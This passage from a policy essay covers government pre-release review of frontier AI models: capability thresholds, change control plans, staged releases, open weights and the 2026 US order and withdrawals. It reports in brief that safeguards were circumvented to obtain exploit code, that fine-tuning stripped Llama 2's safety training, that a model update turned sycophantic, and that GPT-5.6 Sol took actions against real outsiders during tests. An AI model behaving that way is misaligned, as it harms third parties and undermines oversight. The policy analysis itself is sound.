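A government could avoid many of these reviews by checking only changes that cross a stated threshold. The FDA already does this for many medical devices. Makers need new clearance for a software change only if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and they can fix most minor bugs without it.

For AI, the threshold could be a score on a test of hacking or biological knowledge. Developers would run a short test on every new version, and only versions that scored above the threshold would get a full review. After President Trump signed the June order, David Sacks described it this way, saying officials meant it for a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not for each small update.

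The rule has to compare a new model with the last one that officials reviewed, because small changes add up. Suppose the rule requires a full review whenever a model's score rises by 10 percent. Five updates of 4 percent each would raise the score by 22 percent in total, but none would trigger a review if the developer compared each version only with the one before.

A capability threshold also misses faults that have nothing to do with capability. The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic but no better at hacking, so it would have passed. Thresholds therefore suit a short list of severe, measurable dangers, and other rules would have to cover sycophancy, bad medical advice and similar problems.

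### Approving future changes in advance

Medical software raised the same difficulty some years ago, because makers wanted to keep retraining their products on new data. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company asks for permission to make future changes when it first applies to sell the product. In February 2020 the agency authorised AI software that guides people taking ultrasound pictures of the heart, and the maker had included such a plan. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 explains how it works:

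1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make. For software that finds tumours in scans, one might be retraining it to read images from a new type of scanner.
2. For each change, the maker writes a protocol. This covers the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how users will receive the update.
3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
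4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the product itself.
5. After approval, the maker can make a listed change without asking again, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes. It keeps records of what it did. If the version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan, and a significant change that isn't on the list needs a new application.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and described at the initial assessment don't require a new assessment.

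An AI developer could use a plan like this for its routine updates. It might list new filters, new standing instructions and further training to reduce needless refusals. The protocol could require each updated model to score no higher on hacking tests than the last reviewed version, within a small margin, and to resist the same attempts at misuse. The plan should always let the developer restore an earlier approved version immediately. That would answer the complaint about repairs, because the earlier version would not need to be judged again.

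The method works less well for a new generation of models. A maker of tumour software knows that the next version will still look for tumours. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't predict which new skills the next version will have, and officials can't approve a change in advance if nobody can describe it. The plan also binds only the company that wrote it. If a customer gives the model access to a bank account, the developer's tests may no longer be a good guide to how it will behave. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict such uses through its terms and watch for violations, but it will miss some.

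### Releasing in stages

A developer can also let some people use a model while the review continues, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model to some of its customers. According to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS and Anthropic gave priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software, because hundreds of millions of people rely on what they make.

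A staged release can limit what a model does as well as who can use it. According to mythos.one, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. The public version declines risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while vetted researchers get a version with looser limits. Most people can therefore use the model before Anthropic settles who may use its dangerous skills.

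Staged release reduces the drawbacks of waiting, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the first users. A security company with early access can sell a better service than a competitor without it. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that organisations outside the chosen group may also be less prepared for new attacks.

### Models that nobody can recall

Every method so far depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once people have copied published weights, the developer can offer a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and criminals have good reason to keep using the old one.

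Meta discovered in 2023 how hard it is to control copies of a model. In February it offered LLaMA, an early language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum and they spread from there, which ended the staged release without any decision by Meta.

Safeguards inside an open-weight model don't last either. Later in 2023, Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 by training it a little further on examples of obeying harmful requests. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block such training or inspect the result, but it can't do either once others have the weights.

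The usual argument about pace reverses for open-weight models, which people may keep using for ten years. A 30-day review is less than 1 percent of that time, compared with 36 percent of the time that Fable 5 spent as Anthropic's newest public model. The developer still loses a month when its model is most competitive, which could matter a great deal to a small company. But the check covers a much longer period of possible harm to society, and no later check can replace it.

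Reviewers could let the developer offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights some months later if nothing serious went wrong. Publishing the weights is irreversible, and this would delay it without keeping the model from ordinary users.

A national review wouldn't cover open-weight models published abroad, but it could still keep the most capable models from spreading as long as domestic developers are ahead.

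### The American order of June 2026

The United States tried several of these ideas in 2026, mostly without planning to. Anthropic took the first step on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to security researchers, though no law required this. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he accepted the company's reason for the restriction.

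The US government already tested models under agreements with developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tillipman (2026) in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested going further and vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", Just Security reported.

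Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May inviting developers to give the government access to their models up to 90 days before release. The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks called the president that morning. He reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead.

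Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as modest as such an order could be. They predicted that if it were dropped, officials would still intervene in AI case by case, without stable rules. This is largely what happened over the next two months, even though Trump did sign an order.

He signed it on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. The text of Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register sets out this process:

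- Several agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

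This approach combines a threshold with a staged release, and in principle it is a sensible answer to the objection that checks can't keep pace with software. Most updates would fall below the threshold, and the government would have a short period to examine the rest.

But the 30 days end when the first partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have the model to themselves. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

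The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. It also warns that hackers may target the sensitive model details that agencies collect. A voluntary check will work worst on reckless developers, who most need it but can decline to take part.

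### Anthropic's models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

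The government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said the flaws were minor, already known and ones that other public models could find. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

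Anthropic may be right about the demonstration, but it had an obvious interest in playing it down, and the government didn't publish its evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a serious danger or overreacted to a small one.

Anthropic had also worked with the government, AISI and others to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Those tests found no universal way around them, though Anthropic had said from the start that narrower methods would probably exist. The withdrawal therefore shows that a check before release can settle little if nobody has agreed what result is good enough.

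On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after CAISI reviewed new safeguards. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the disputed technique more than 99 percent of the time.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached three conditions to lifting the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

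Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or 23 percent of its time as Anthropic's newest public model. A planned 14-day review would have been shorter and far less disruptive, because customers would not yet have started to rely on the model. The order worked quickly only because Anthropic controlled access to the model, and it would have achieved very little if the company had published the weights.

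### GPT-5.6 held back

The administration next turned to OpenAI. It had said little when the company updated another model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 22 June, although Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the model's hacking ability rivalled that of Mythos. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber for security companies and researchers, which may explain why the administration treated it differently, but nobody can check this because there are no published criteria.

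Within days, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the administration made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability and wasn't taking a stricter approach in general.

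OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company and had been previewing the model for a month. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not this severely. Under OpenAI's own rules, the model was below the "critical" level for hacking. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in tests against two web browsers, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but hadn't produced a working one.

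CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given it the "green light".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. He told CNBC that government testing is good if the process is "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). This process was fairly quick, but outsiders can't judge whether it was fair because they don't know what the government asked for or which changes it accepted.

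The two cases show that officials can examine a frontier model in weeks, which weakens the claim that any review must outlast the product. They are weaker evidence that a permanent system could work as quickly, because both companies cooperated and Altman dealt directly with two cabinet secretaries. A government couldn't give that much attention to six models at once.

A quick review may also be shallow. The June order covers hacking ability, which was officials' main public concern with both companies, but not whether a model will stay under control. Later in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, took two actions against real outsiders during AISI's tests. AISI had switched off the filters, so these actions don't prove that the American tests failed, but a test of skill alone wouldn't have predicted them.

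### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working process. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The tests measure models' hacking ability and remain voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

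In early September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies over the secrecy. A coalition from the left and right also called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. These developers particularly need clear rules in advance because nobody can undo their releases.

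The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Tillipman, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its assessments while they implemented the order.

Some secrecy is justified, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train their models to do well on them, and published attack methods would help criminals. But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules. A government can publish which abilities it tests, how long it may take, who decides and how a company can object, while keeping every question classified.

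The US administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Opponents of a British law on AI tests fear that Britain would lose this early access if it passed one, but the episode suggests that it could lose some access even without a law.

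In Washington, making rules for AI has been slower than testing it. Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. That is longer than Fable 5 lasted as Anthropic's newest public model. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of three areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The task force's leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late incident reports, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

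### Is this a licensing system?

Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan, who report both comments, also cite critics who warn that a government without published criteria or an appeal process could favour some companies over others.

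Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that a series of steps together gave the president control over standards, early access and release dates, though no single step created a licence. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and Conner thinks OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. He also imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the other party.

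Conner has no evidence that anything like this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he argues that outsiders could not tell whether it was.

The administration rejects the charge. An official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Tests and meetings with government experts were voluntary, the official said, and the June order bars any compulsory licence.

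The official is right about the order, but the order's ban on licensing is narrower than the official's answer suggests. The clause means only that nothing in its own section authorises a licensing requirement. It doesn't restrict the Commerce Department's separate power over exports, which the government used against Anthropic. The main export control law, passed in 2018, also exempts most decisions under it from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies. A company that refused a voluntary request could therefore face a compulsory order that it would struggle to challenge in court.

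No company has publicly refused, so it isn't certain what would happen if one did. The administration could make its account much more convincing by publishing the framework and promising not to use export controls against a developer merely for staying out of it. For now, it is misleading to call OpenAI's position in June voluntary, even though the order itself is.

Government contracts could add to the pressure. Tillipman expects agencies to prefer suppliers that have been through the tests, and later to require the tests. FedRAMP, a security scheme for cloud services, started as guidance, became in practice a condition of selling to the government, and eventually became law. The large developers all want government business. They had also seen the government label Anthropic a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology over a contract dispute earlier in the year,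 although a court temporarily blocked both measures.

None of this is good evidence against the formal approval some people want, because an approval law would normally state what a company must show, set a deadline and let the company challenge a refusal. The American process has had no public standard, deadline or means of appeal. On the day it withdrew its models, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

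Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside testers, while the NSA supplied the secret details of threats in a separate annex. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote of Congress to overturn the decision. These proposals are compatible and needn't slow checks. Developers that know the standard can prepare their evidence while a model is in training, so officials would have less to ask for when it is ready.
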